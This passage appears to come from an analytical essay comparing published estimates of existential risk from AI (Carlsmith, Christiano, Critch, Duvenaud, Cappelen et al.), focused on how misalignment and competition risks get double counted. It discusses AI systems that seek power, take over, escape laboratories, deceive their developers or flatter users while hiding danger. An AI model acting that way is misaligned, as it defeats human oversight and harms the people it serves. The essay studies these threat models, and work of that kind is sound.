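One of the authors objected that Davidson had underrated how economic and cultural losses reinforce each other. Davidson then restated the argument as "competitive pressure to hand off to misaligned AI" and said he accepted it in that form. That makes it a mixed scenario, like the Alder case, so anyone whose misalignment estimate already includes such cases should not add a separate figure for this kind of gradual disempowerment.

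### Two standards of alignment

Jan Kulveit replied that the debate needed a clearer definition of misalignment, and offered two standards. Under the first, an aligned AI "does what the developer wants and approves", and does not do egregiously badly when the developer's wishes conflict. He said that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment can happen even if AI meets this standard, and need not end with a few humans in power. Under the second, an aligned AI carries out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Kulveit agreed that gradual disempowerment involves misalignment by this second standard.

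The conclusion follows almost automatically from the second standard, because AI that served humanity's considered values, and was capable enough to act on them, would not help bring about a future that humanity would reject. The dispute is therefore about the first standard, and Davidson did disagree there. He said that if AI met that standard, gradual disempowerment would worry him much less than power-seeking AI does now.

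A commenter asked Kulveit whether the systems that corrupt sensors and mislead investors in Christiano's two stories fall substantially short of the developer standard. The answer affects the count because, if the systems meet that standard, Kulveit would class them as aligned, although Christiano offered them as examples of misalignment.

Kulveit added that people will align institutional AI to institutions, not to the individuals nominally in charge. Britain still collects revenue in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how much it collects or how it is spent. If a government's AI served the state in this way, ministers might end up only approving the AI's decisions. Davidson asked why ministers wouldn't notice and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal purpose of protecting its people. Another commenter objected that English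 kings did not lose power through a slow, unnoticed process. One was beheaded and another overthrown, and their successors gave up power partly because they knew this.

One of Kulveit's co-authors disagreed, saying that relying on misalignment is "an extremely weak condition". This co-author thought that current systems are already misaligned and that the race to build AI shows gradual disempowerment has begun. The co-author also expected safety to remain costly, so competition would stop people from adopting an alignment solution even if researchers found one.

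This is a good reason not to dismiss the risk for involving misalignment, but it doesn't make the risk a separate category. It could also inflate the misalignment category, because if every current system counts as misaligned, nearly any future AI catastrophe will involve misaligned systems. Such a catastrophe is a misalignment catastrophe only if the systems' misalignment was a necessary cause.

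### Would people ask aligned AI for advice?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in another discussion of the paper that solving single-single alignment at little extra cost would prevent the disaster. In his view, people would ask their AI systems what a proposed form of government or company would lead to, and if the answer was that humans would lose all control, they would choose something else. Ministers and shareholders would do this to protect their own power, even without an agreement with their rivals. Greenblatt agreed that aligning AI to an arbitrary institutional goal could be disastrous, but he expected the people in charge to avoid giving away their power this way.

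Kulveit thought this overestimated how much freedom chief executives and prime ministers have. In his experience, they largely serve the institutions they lead, and receive money and status in return. He also imagined asking a well-behaved AI how to stop gradual disempowerment. It might reply that the government needs massive reform, but that it can't legally help anyone destabilize the government.

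Steven Byrnes, who also works on alignment, doubted that people would use good advice. Hugo Chávez could have asked the world's best economists about price controls in Venezuela, and Byrnes saw no reason to expect better results from giving such a leader an AI. He also questioned Christiano's assumption that an AI whose owner ends up dead must have been misaligned. If the owner wanted above all to avoid unwelcome questions, an AI that respected that wish might still count as aligned.

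Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that good AI advice was the biggest reason for hope. But he noted that people can see a world war coming and still fail to prevent it. He also thought governments might keep fully capable AI for themselves and give the public only restricted versions that wouldn't help people organize effective opposition.

Another participant imagined a contest in which one team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible, and the other adds the condition that humans must stay in charge. The participant predicted that the first team would win and its humans would lose control. Greenblatt replied that an aligned AI could compete just as hard for the second team and let that team's humans decide later how to use what it won. Keeping people alive would cost little, since feeding everyone currently takes about 1% of world GDP.

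He worked through a version with two AI companies, one of which doesn't care whether humans keep control. The careful company's position is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, and the winner takes everything. If alignment is solved, the careful company wins about half the time. If not, it might spend a month on alignment, with a 50% chance of success. It would then finish first only if it had started more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 2/6, so its chance of winning with an aligned system would be

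2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6.

The chance that humans keep control falls from 1/2 to 1/6. Half of that drop comes from finishing later and half from failing to align the system. Greenblatt did not think "gradual disempowerment" was the right name for the failure, because the careful company had failed at alignment and the people at the other company had never wanted to keep control.

Greenblatt and Davidson make the stronger case about people at the top, because nobody convincingly explained how rulers with truthful advisers would all lose power. Their argument is weaker if the advisers aren't truthful. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson described how this could happen even with alignment technically solved. Companies might decline to sell truthful AI because it made them look bad and customers preferred flattery, and they might then deceive themselves too. He found this more convincing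 than he had expected, though he still didn't think it very likely.

### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes the picture of society in Kulveit and colleagues' work and in Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk. He argues that they treat technology as the main force in history and include only feedback that makes matters worse, so the people in their accounts slide into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects major disruption to begin earlier, because people will react to what they believe AI is about to do, much as depositors who believe a healthy bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money.

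The criticism is somewhat overstated. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, which they argue AI would weaken. They also consider how markets, states and culture might correct one another, but argue that this could backfire. Jedlička's point about timing is harder to answer, because people could organize while employers and governments still need them.

Resistance would make gradual disempowerment less likely, whether it is classed as misalignment or as a competitive catastrophe. Anyone who estimates its probability by assuming that nobody resists effectively should therefore lower the figure before adding it to a total. But resistance might also lead to other catastrophes, such as a war fought with obedient AI, which would need a separate estimate.

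### How the standard changes the numbers

A hypothetical example shows what the choice of standard does to an estimate. Suppose that 22 of 100 equally likely futures end in existential catastrophe. In 10 of them, misaligned systems seize power against their developers' wishes. In the other 12, competition leads people to give up control gradually:

- In 4, the systems deceive even the companies that developed them.
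- In 5, the systems do what those companies approve of, which includes flattering users and hiding the danger from them.
- In 3, the systems serve their users faithfully, but the users can't agree to stop competing.

Suppose also that better-aligned systems would have prevented the catastrophe in each case: systems that obeyed their developers in the first 4, systems that were honest with their users in the next 5, and systems that served humanity as a whole in the last 3.

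| An aligned AI is one that... | Misalignment catastrophes | Competition only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| does what its developer wants and approves | 14% | 8% | 22% |
| also tells its users the truth and serves their interests | 19% | 3% | 22% |
| serves humanity's considered values | 22% | 0% | 22% |

The futures are the same in every row, but raising the standard moves 8 percentage points into the misalignment column, and by the last row gradual disempowerment is no longer a separate risk. Kulveit's first standard corresponds to the top row and his second to the bottom row. When Davidson and Greenblatt assume that people will have truthful advisers, they usually mean something like the middle row.

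Mixing the rows leads to double counting. If one author reports 22% for misalignment using the strictest standard, and another reports 8% for gradual disempowerment using the developer standard, adding them gives 30%. Adding the full 12% for gradual disempowerment to the first author's 22% gives 34%, but the correct total is 22% in both cases.

Splitting the risks by speed can cause a similar problem. Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is some gradual disempowerment followed by a faster loss of control, such as a coup once much of the military is automated. Different authors could count that future as gradual disempowerment because of how it began or as a takeover because of how it ended.

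### Duvenaud's 70–80%

In the same interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, asked Duvenaud to divide his probability of a bad outcome between acute and gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud instead gave a single estimate for "doom" by 2100, 70% to 80%. He used "doom" to mean that almost everything he values has been destroyed and that whatever forces run civilization no longer aim at anything worthwhile, but not necessarily that everyone is dead.

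Duvenaud's figure is a total, but readers could easily mistake it for an estimate of gradual disempowerment alone. He gave it while promoting that argument, and Wiblin's written summary puts it soon after the claim that humanity could lose control even with alignment solved. A reader who made that mistake and added 20% for misaligned takeover would get 90% to 100%. His figure probably already includes much of that 20%, since he had just told Wiblin that he remained very worried about acute loss of control.

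The figure also depends heavily on which futures Duvenaud considers bad. He counts it as doom if competition replaces humanity with other beings, even fairly interesting ones. When Wiblin asked for his probability if he considered a future of flourishing competition good, Duvenaud said only 5% or 10%, mostly for the chance that a stable dominant power would impose the wrong values. So 60 to 75 percentage points depend on a value judgment. The beings that win the competition could be misaligned AI systems, so those points are not an estimate of competitive catastrophe.

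## Carlsmith's chain of premises: competition counted inside a misalignment estimate

Duvenaud gave a single total, so readers cannot tell how much of it comes from competition. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, showed how he reached his figure in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He split one route to catastrophe into six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied them to get about 5% by 2070. He presented the result as the risk from misaligned AI that seeks power, but competition between developers raises several of the six probabilities.

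### The six premises

The premises are about what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These are AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as science, hacking or military planning. They also make and carry out plans, and have a fairly accurate picture of what gaining or losing power would lead to. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises hold.

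| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers become able to build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would seek power against their designers' wishes are much easier to build than safe ones, yet still look worth deploying | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
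| 5. Their power-seeking grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the total to more than 10%. The note gives no new probabilities for the premises, so readers can't tell what had made him more pessimistic. If he had come to think alignment was harder, he might have doubled premise 3 to 80%, which would give 10.3%. If he had come to think people would be worse at responding to trouble, he might have raised premise 4 to 90% and premise 5 to 60%, which would give 10.7%.

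Carlsmith was not confident in any of these numbers. In the comments on his forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), he said that low and high guesses for the premises gave overall estimates from 0.1% to 40%, and that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was far too low. He suspected the method, because multiplying many probabilities together makes almost any answer small. Paul Christiano replied that most events this specific don't happen, and that the argument does need several things to go wrong.

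Carlsmith had tried to guard against the problem with a version with only three premises, which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product, 4.6%, should have been at least as high as the original estimate, because the shorter version doesn't require strong incentives, but he regarded differences of this size as noise.

### Where competition enters

Carlsmith's 80% for premise 2, about incentives, rests mainly on usefulness, although competition would seem to fit naturally there. Planning and strategic awareness help with running a company or designing an experiment, so even a developer with no rivals would want that help. Carlsmith also counts incentives to build something with a property nobody wants. For example, if people want tables and the cheapest ones are made of flammable wood, there are incentives to make flammable tables.

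Competition matters more in premise 3, which combines a technical claim with a claim about what developers will accept. Developers might deploy a dangerous system because it deceived them in testing or because they overestimated their control over it. They might also know about the danger and deploy it anyway because they are in a race. Alignment work takes time that a developer could spend making its system more capable, so a developer that fears losing its lead cuts this work short. Its rivals then have a reason to do the same, which puts more pressure on the first developer.

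Carlsmith compares such systems to genetically engineered chimpanzees that are smarter than people. The chimpanzees would design vaccines or plan election campaigns in return for food and entertainment, but would take power if they got the chance. Some politicians and companies would use them despite the danger, and those who refused would lose elections or fall behind their competitors.

He gives a similar reason for premise 4. He expects the least responsible developers to use APS systems despite the risk, and others to come under pressure to follow so that they aren't left behind.

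Premise 5 concerns whether people can correct the problem once it becomes serious. Safer systems may cost more or perform worse, a penalty known as an alignment tax. Without strong coordination, developers who accept this penalty fall behind those who don't, and so do people who use safe AI to contain dangerous AI. Carlsmith doubts that early warnings would be enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, yet the problem is still getting worse.

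Carlsmith doesn't assume that competition always makes developers reckless. Drug companies also gain from being first, but regulation, legal liability and market forces seem to have kept them from abandoning safety. In the forum discussion, he said that his earlier thinking about races to be first had relied on abstract models that could apply to many industries, and that he now saw the effect of these races on AI as a more empirical question.

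Carlsmith's footnote on definitions matters as much as any of his probabilities because it assigns mixed scenarios to misalignment. If a designer thinks a system is likely to seek power, doesn't want it to, and deploys it anyway, Carlsmith counts the result as unintended and therefore misaligned, though he admits that this choice isn't particularly principled. The rule covers cases like Alder's, where the directors knew about the flaw, provided that the system seeks power.

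He also includes catastrophes in which many systems each do a little harm and no single one is responsible, so his figure covers many structural cases. He had considered and disagreed with Critch's view that research should focus on many people delegating to many AI systems. He wrote that he would feel substantially better about the situation if researchers solved single-single alignment.

### How much of the 5% depends on competition

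Carlsmith didn't estimate this. The table below is an illustration, and its probabilities are invented except for those in the first row. Each of the other rows represents a hypothetical world without competitive pressure. These rows use lower probabilities for premises 3 and 4, where his explanations mention competition directly, and keep his original values for the other four.

| Assumed effect of competition | Premise 3 without it | Premise 4 without it | Risk without it | Part of the 5.1% that depends on it |
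|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 65% | 5.1% | 0 points |
| Small | 35% | 60% | 4.1% | 1.0 point |
| Moderate | 25% | 45% | 2.2% | 2.9 points |
| Large | 10% | 20% | 0.4% | 4.7 points |

If the effect is moderate, lowering premise 3 alone reduces the risk from 5.1% to 3.2%, and lowering premise 4 as well reduces it to 2.2%. The other 2.9 points are mixed scenarios, so more than half of the figure labeled "misalignment" would also depend on competition, even though neither premise changed drastically.

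Carlsmith's shorter version offers one clue about which row is closest. He lowered premise 3 from 40% to 35% there because he was no longer assuming strong incentives to build APS systems. If 40% applies to the 80% of cases with strong incentives, the probability in the remaining 20% must be about 15%, because

0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%.

So he seems to have thought that strong incentives more than double the chance that dangerous systems will look worth deploying. But most of these incentives come from usefulness, and the 15% is very sensitive to rounding, so this is weak evidence about competition.

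The subtraction in the table also assumes that competition never prevents a catastrophe. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned system might have to compete with other misaligned systems, which could stop it from taking over. If competition sometimes helps like this, the mixed scenarios make up more of the 5.1% than the table shows. Competition also affects premise 1, since APS systems might not arrive until after 2070 without a race. That would lower the estimate for 2070. But under the reading adopted earlier, competition isn't a necessary cause of a catastrophe if it only makes the catastrophe happen sooner.

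Now suppose another author puts competitive catastrophe by 2070 at 4%. Of this, 2.9 percentage points are for scenarios in which competition leads people to deploy misaligned systems that seize power, and 1.1 points are for scenarios in which rivals hand control to obedient systems. Carlsmith's estimate already includes the first kind of scenario, so adding the full 4% to it gives 9.1%, when the correct total for the two categories is 6.2%. Readers can calculate the correct total only if the second author reports the 1.1 points separately.

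Doubts about misalignment should also lower part of a race estimate. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) treats Carlsmith's premises as a leading version of the argument but disputes the claim that misaligned systems would seek power on a catastrophic scale. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, and it refused.

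A refusal in conversation is weak evidence about what a more capable system would do over a long task with real power available. Thorstad's broader point is stronger. The usefulness of power doesn't show that a system would disempower everyone to get it. If he is right, the 2.9 points of mixed scenarios shrink along with the rest of Carlsmith's figure, but the 1.1 points stay the same because those futures don't depend on an AI system seeking power.

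### What the 5% leaves out

Using Carlsmith's figure as the total risk of AI catastrophe causes the opposite error. He describes it as a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI by 2070, because such a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. A system might escape from a laboratory even though nobody wanted to deploy it, or a system without all three APS properties might seek power.

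Carlsmith would add "a percentage point or two" for these cases, which brings his 2021 estimate to between 6% and 7%. He was less exact in the forum discussion, where he said he didn't think the cases most salient to him made up more than about half the risk. If they made up exactly half, the total would be just over 10%.

One commenter asked about a teenager who carelessly builds a misaligned APS system in a basement, in a world where everyone else finds alignment easy. Premise 3 would be false in that world, but the resulting catastrophe would still be due to misalignment, and it wouldn't require any competition.

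The extra point or two covers only power-seeking AI. Carlsmith explicitly excludes catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people, and those in which misaligned systems do damage without seeking power. The second exclusion might remove some of the futures in Christiano's *What failure looks like*, where AI advisers mislead investors but need not be seeking power. So the 5% estimate is incomplete even for misalignment. It also excludes catastrophes caused by competition between owners of obedient systems, and any catastrophe after 2070.

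The researcher Haydn Belfield pointed out that Carlsmith's estimate excludes human power grabs. Carlsmith had listed 11 ways an AI system might gain power, and Belfield thought 10 of them would work equally well for a small group of people who controlled advanced AI. Carlsmith replied that such misuse worried him too, but that he had wanted to focus on misalignment. His estimate therefore leaves out the permanent oligarchies that Davidson discussed.

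Wei Dai made the general point in the same discussion in June 2021. Defining "existential risk from misaligned AI" narrowly can lower the estimate by moving some futures out of that category and into AI risk in general. Readers who see only the smaller figure may feel safer than they should. Dai asked Carlsmith for his estimates of existential risk from AI overall and from all sources. Having both would also help readers compare authors, because differences in general optimism distort relative figures less than absolute ones.

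Dai's point applies to details as well as to broad categories. Carlsmith's estimate includes takeovers by many systems acting separately. Someone who shared all his beliefs but counted only takeovers by a single dominant system would report a probability below his 5.1%.

A reader can count some risks twice and leave others out in the same estimate. Adding a race estimate to Carlsmith's figure gives 9.1%, which is too high for misalignment and race risks combined. It could still be too low for AI risk as a whole, because it leaves out risks from oligarchies and from individuals who misuse AI. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

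### Doom as the failure of four safeguards

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, begin with the ways humanity might survive. They describe four, any one of which would be enough:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful.
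- **Alignment:** powerful AI systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system that has such a goal.

Humanity is doomed only if all four fail. The probability of doom is therefore the product of four failure probabilities, each of which assumes that the safeguards higher on the list have already failed. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of working, the result is 6.25%. It falls to 0.01% if each has a 90% chance, and rises to about 66% if each has a 10% chance. Cappelen and colleagues reject the most optimistic figure and suggest that the risk is at least 5%. (For someone who gives each safeguard between a 5% and a 25% chance, they report a range of 24% to 81%, but the lower end should be 32%.)

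Competition matters most for the ban. Each developer could gain a great deal by continuing, while everyone shares the danger, and if one developer stops alone, its rivals will keep racing. But a ban could also fail without rivalry, if people didn't believe in the danger or found the benefits of AI too tempting. Competition also makes alignment harder, because companies in conflict will each want AI workers that pursue their own company's interests against the others'.

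Competition and misalignment are therefore steps in one chain. Every catastrophe in it involves both a failed ban and failed alignment. In the 50% version, a ban that was certain to work would remove the whole 6.25% risk, and so would alignment that was certain to work. Adding the two reductions gives 12.5%, which counts the same risk twice, just as adding the cancers due to smoking to those due to alcohol counts some cancers twice.

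The chain can also show how much of the risk depends on competition. Suppose that without rivalry, the chance of a lasting ban would rise from 50% to 80% and nothing else would change. The probability of doom would fall from 6.25% to 2.5%, so competition would account for 3.75 percentage points.

Each future in which humanity survives is credited to the first safeguard in the order that works. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to waiting on a desert island for a boat from either of two companies. If both send one, you still leave on only one boat, so what matters is whether the second company would send one if the first didn't. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones fail, the technical plateau accounts for 50% of futures, the ban for 25%, alignment for 12.5% and oversight for 6.25%, which add up to the 93.75% chance of survival. But if the safeguards were independent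 and alignment came first, alignment would account for 50%, and the chance of survival would be the same.

Cappelen and colleagues use "alignment" to mean only that AI systems lack the goal of destroying humanity. A system that helped terrorists destroy humanity, exactly as they intended, wouldn't count as aligned under this definition, although it wouldn't be misaligned in the sense used for misalignment catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues deliberately include misuse in their total, and don't divide that total among the different ways AI might destroy humanity.

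Cappelen and colleagues' 6.25% is close to Carlsmith's 5.1%, but it covers the next few thousand years rather than the period to 2070. It includes extinction, a drastic fall in population and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not a world where AI systems govern and leave people free in their private lives. Carlsmith would probably count that world if people had lost power permanently and against their will. Apart from such cases, the catastrophes in Carlsmith's estimate also belong in theirs, so adding the two figures would count most of his 5.1% twice.

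## Christiano's and Critch's totals: two ways to make categories add up

Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch, who disagreed in 2021 about whether the production web was a failure of alignment or of coordination, have since published fuller sets of probabilities. Christiano's 2023 figures sort futures by how they end, while Critch's 2024 figures sort them by which event comes first. Either method can produce a total that counts no future twice. But neither gave a figure for competition, and readers can't work one out from the rest.

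### Christiano's figures

Christiano wrote his list after people misinterpreted a few numbers he had quoted on a podcast. He defined an AI takeover as an outcome in which AI systems govern the world and people have failed to build systems that share human values or care a lot about helping. Such a takeover wouldn't necessarily kill anyone. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labor obsolete. He gave three main estimates and subdivided each.

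| Estimate | Parts |
|---|---|
| AI takeover: 22% | 15% by systems that humans build; 7% by smarter systems that AI builds later |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI: 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within 10 years of powerful AI: 46% | 22% takeover; 9% deaths without a takeover; 15% other damage, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments |

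The three main estimates add up to 88%, but that sum doesn't measure anything, because the 46% already contains the other two. Out of 100 equally likely futures, 11 have a takeover that kills most people within the ten years, and these appear in all three estimates. Another 11 have a takeover without those deaths and appear in two. The 9 futures in which most people die without a takeover also appear in two, and the remaining 15 damaged futures appear only in the last. The sum is therefore

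3 × 11 + 2 × 11 + 2 × 9 + 15 = 88.

Counting each future once gives 11 + 11 + 9 + 15 = 46.

Readers had trouble seeing this. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* collects diagrams that readers drew to make sense of the list, including a flow chart by Michael Trazzi with some guessed flows. One commenter, whose own estimate was 80–90%, had thought Christiano's was closer to 20% than to 50%, possibly because they took something like the takeover figure as the total.

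Christiano wouldn't blame AI for all of the 46%. He thought AI might speed up technological change so much that something else, such as a new kind of war, killed people soon afterward, and he wouldn't describe those deaths as "from AI". His takeover estimate is 22%, which leaves 24 of the 46 points outside it. A writer could therefore defend quoting either 22% or 46% as his estimate of "AI risk", depending on whether the phrase covers AI's indirect effects.

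By "most humans die" Christiano meant that more than half do, but when he added up the 46% he called the 9 points for that outcome "additional extinction probability". A war that killed 60% of people might leave survivors who eventually recovered. If 4 of the 9 points were for cases like that, the total would be 42%. Christiano acknowledged in the comments that he had been imprecise. He had also warned readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, since he might say 33% one day and 66% another, so a correction of this size wouldn't change his view.

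### Whether the time limits match

The 46% covers the ten years after people build powerful AI. The 22% has no stated deadline, and 7 points of it are for a takeover "some day further down the line". Strictly, a takeover 30 years after powerful AI belongs in the 22% but not in the 46%, so Christiano shouldn't have included the whole 22% in the 46%. When a commenter asked about this, he replied that almost all of his takeover probability fell within the ten years and that his views weren't precise enough to separate the rest. The sum is therefore approximately right.

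The time limit causes more trouble when readers divide the figures. The 11% includes only deaths within ten years, so dividing it by the 22% chance of takeover gives a 50% chance that a takeover kills most people in that period. As another commenter pointed out, if takeovers that kill most people later have a probability of 3%, the chance that a takeover ever kills most people is 14/22, or 64%.

The ten years also have no fixed start date. If powerful AI arrives in 2045, Christiano's 46% covers the period to 2055. Comparing it with Carlsmith's estimate for the period up to 2070 would require a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive.

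### Where competition is in Christiano's list

Competition could contribute to every part of the 46%. A developer in a race might launch a system that takes over, rival states might fight a war with new weapons, and a government might make an unwise permanent commitment because it fears falling behind. Christiano's figures don't include a separate estimate for competition, and they are consistent with it being necessary in nearly all of these futures or in almost none.

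The risk from misalignment is easier to estimate from Christiano's figures, because his 22% for takeover approximates it fairly well. He counts a takeover only if people failed to build AI that shares their values or cares a lot about them. But AI advisers that mislead people until they ruin their own society would also be misaligned, and Christiano would probably count that future in the 15 percentage points he gives to other damage.

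Measuring the part that depends on competition would require his probabilities for a world without rivalry. In the comments, he instead considered what would happen if nobody made any effort to avoid a takeover, and put the chance that human-built systems would take over at about 50%, compared with 15% in his actual forecast. He doubted that "no effort" described a coherent world, because it is hard to separate regulation from what companies would do voluntarily.

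"No competition" has the same problem. Christiano thought companies might prevent a takeover simply because they wanted to make a good product. Removing competition would remove the pressure to hurry but also some of that incentive, so an author who estimates the effect of competition has to say which parts of it are assumed absent.

### Leaving room for the unexpected

One commenter replied to Christiano with a similar list that reserved 33% for outcomes that fit none of its categories. The commenter gave a 60% chance that people would solve alignment before AI took over the world, assuming one or the other happened. The commenter also gave misuse of AI a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The resulting list was 24% for takeover, 31% for doom, 36% for a good outcome and 33% for the unknown.

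These add up to 124%, because doom includes takeover. The commenter didn't show the calculation, but the following steps reproduce the figures:

- Takeover: 67% × 90% × 40% = 24%
- Misuse: 67% × 10% = 7%
- Good outcome: 67% × 90% × 60% = 36%

Takeover and misuse make up the 31% for doom, which adds up to 100% with the other 36% and 33%. The original 40% for takeover becomes 24 percentage points of the total because it applies only to futures that fit the categories and don't end in misuse. Adding the original 40% for takeover and 10% for misuse would give 50% for doom.

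The unclassified third of the probability matters more than any of these adjustments, because the chance of an existential catastrophe is 31% if all those futures turn out well and 64% if they all turn out badly. Christiano's list has no such category, so readers can't tell how much of his remaining 54% covers futures he expects to go well and how much covers futures he hasn't imagined. The commenter suspected that the similarity between the two lists mostly showed how little people can learn from such numbers.

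### Critch's figures

Critch estimated in 2024 that humanity had an 85% chance of being extinct by 2050. He gave 35% to extinction from losing control of one of the first few artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems, which can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. He gave "an additional 50%" to a slower process in which people keep control of the early systems but gradually cede the Earth to AGI and die out through pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict.

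He calls the slower process industrial dehumanization. As in the production web, companies automate until the economy no longer needs people, but in 2024 Critch emphasized the people who would accept this result more than he had before. He calls their attitude successionism, the acceptance of machines as a species that will replace humanity within our lifetimes. He expected 1–10% of people to tolerate dehumanization and gain power from it until they died too. The AI systems might obey these people perfectly, so he didn't think technical work on obedience would solve the problem.

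Critch based this partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, from which he concluded that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel okay with causing human extinction for the sake of other goals. That is worrying if true, but it only weakly supports a probability of 50%. People who say such things may not act on them, and Critch doesn't explain in detail how a small minority would prevail over everyone else. A commenter objected that people who strongly oppose extinction hold most economic and political power.

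Critch also said when he expected each process to become irreversible. He put 80% of the 35 points for early loss of control, or 28 points, before 2030, and 80% of the 50 points for dehumanization, or 40 points, between 2030 and 2040. That puts 68 of the 85 points before 2040. The post correctly gives the dehumanization figure as 40%, but a passage he quoted from it in the comments has 44%, perhaps from an earlier version.

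### Critch's priority rule

A commenter asked how separate the two kinds of extinction were, since AI capable enough to run a whole economy might also be capable enough to kill everyone quickly. Critch answered by dividing the possibilities into three:

- If losing control leads to extinction, he counts it in the 35%.
- If people don't lose control in this way but dehumanization still drives them extinct, he counts it in the 50%.
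- If people lose control and the AI then drives them extinct through dehumanization, he counts it only in the 35%.

He regarded loss of control as the main cause in the last case, because people could no longer prevent the extinction once they lost control. He had hoped the word "additional" would make this clear, since "one does not generally add probabilities unless the underlying events are disjoint".

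A different priority rule would change the split but not the total. If 15 of the 35 points are for futures in which loss of control leads to dehumanization, counting those futures as dehumanization instead would give 20% for loss of control and 65% for dehumanization.

Critch didn't say how many of the 35 points involve dehumanization, so his figures don't show exactly how likely people are to die out through it. The probability is between 50%, if none of the loss-of-control futures involve it, and 85%, if all of them do. A reader who wants to know how dangerous an economy without people would be should use that range rather than the 50% alone.

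The rule is less clear about late losses of control. The 35% covers only the first few AGI systems. Suppose people keep control of those, automate most of the economy over the next decade, and then lose control of a military system that kills them. Under Critch's answer to the commenter, this future seems to belong in the 35% because people lost control, but under his original description it would belong in the 50%. This case matters because Duvenaud considers something like it the most likely course.

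Critch's total also leaves little room for anything else, because the 35%, the 50% and the 15% chance he gave humanity of surviving add up to 100%. For example, if a terrorist used obedient AI to make a weapon that killed everyone, the extinction would involve neither loss of control nor a gradual handover. Either Critch thought such events too unlikely to affect round numbers, or he included some of them in the 50% under armed conflict.

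### Additional and conditional probabilities

An additional probability is a share of all futures. Critch's 50% means that 50 out of 100 equally likely futures end in dehumanization without an early loss of control. A conditional probability is a share of only those futures that meet some condition. To convert the 50%, one divides it by the 65% of futures that avoid extinction from early loss of control:

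50 / 65 = 77%.

So Critch thought that even if humanity got through the arrival of AGI, it had about a 77% chance of dying out through dehumanization and a 23% chance of surviving.

A reader could easily mistake the 50% for a conditional probability, because Critch writes about dehumanization as something that happens after people have survived the first danger. On that reading, the total would be

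35% + 65% × 50% = 67.5%.

This mistake more than doubles the implied chance of survival, from 15% to 32.5%. The opposite mistake, adding the conditional 77% to 35% as if it were an additional probability, is easier to notice because the total is an impossible 112%. But 67.5% looks reasonable, so only a reader who checks the wording will find the error.

The difference also matters to anyone who uses only part of the estimate. Suppose a reader shares Critch's view of dehumanization but thinks the chance of extinction from early loss of control is only 10%. Adding Critch's 50% gives 60%, which is too low because humanity now survives long enough to face dehumanization in more futures. Applying the 77% to the remaining 90% of futures gives 69%, for a total of 79%.

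For the same reason, eliminating early loss of control would lower the total by less than 35 percentage points. The 35 futures saved from it would still face dehumanization. If they faced the same 77% risk as the others, about 8 of them would survive, and the total would fall from 85% to 77%.

Christiano's 9% and 15% are also additional probabilities. The 9% is for futures in which most people die without a takeover, and the 15% is for other kinds of damage. If he thinks many dystopias would also involve a takeover, he might put the chance of a permanent dystopia well above 15%.

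### Comparing the two methods

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that AI insiders often state their estimates as "p(doom)", which some use to mean literal extinction and others use to include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control. Christiano's p(doom) could therefore be any of his three estimates. His 46% and Critch's 85% cover different outcomes, so they don't show that Critch was about twice as pessimistic.

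| Future | Christiano's category | Critch's category |
|---|---|---|
| A developer in a race launches a misaligned system that takes over and soon kills everyone | Takeover (22%), including deaths from a takeover (11%) | Early loss of control (35%) |
| The same system takes over but lets people live | Takeover (22%) | Survival (15%) |
| Obedient AI runs an economy that uses up what people need to live, and everyone dies within ten years | Deaths without a takeover (9%) | Industrial dehumanization (50%) |
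| A dictator uses obedient AI to rule permanently | Other damage (15%) | Survival (15%) |

Critch's 85% is for extinction, so the closest of Christiano's estimates is the 20% for most humans dying. That estimate also includes disasters with billions of survivors, but it covers only the first ten years after powerful AI. If AI made human labor obsolete in 2030, Christiano's limit would be 2040, while Critch expected the last victims of dehumanization to die between 2040 and 2050. The difference in time limits explains part of the gap between 20% and 85%, but probably not most of it.

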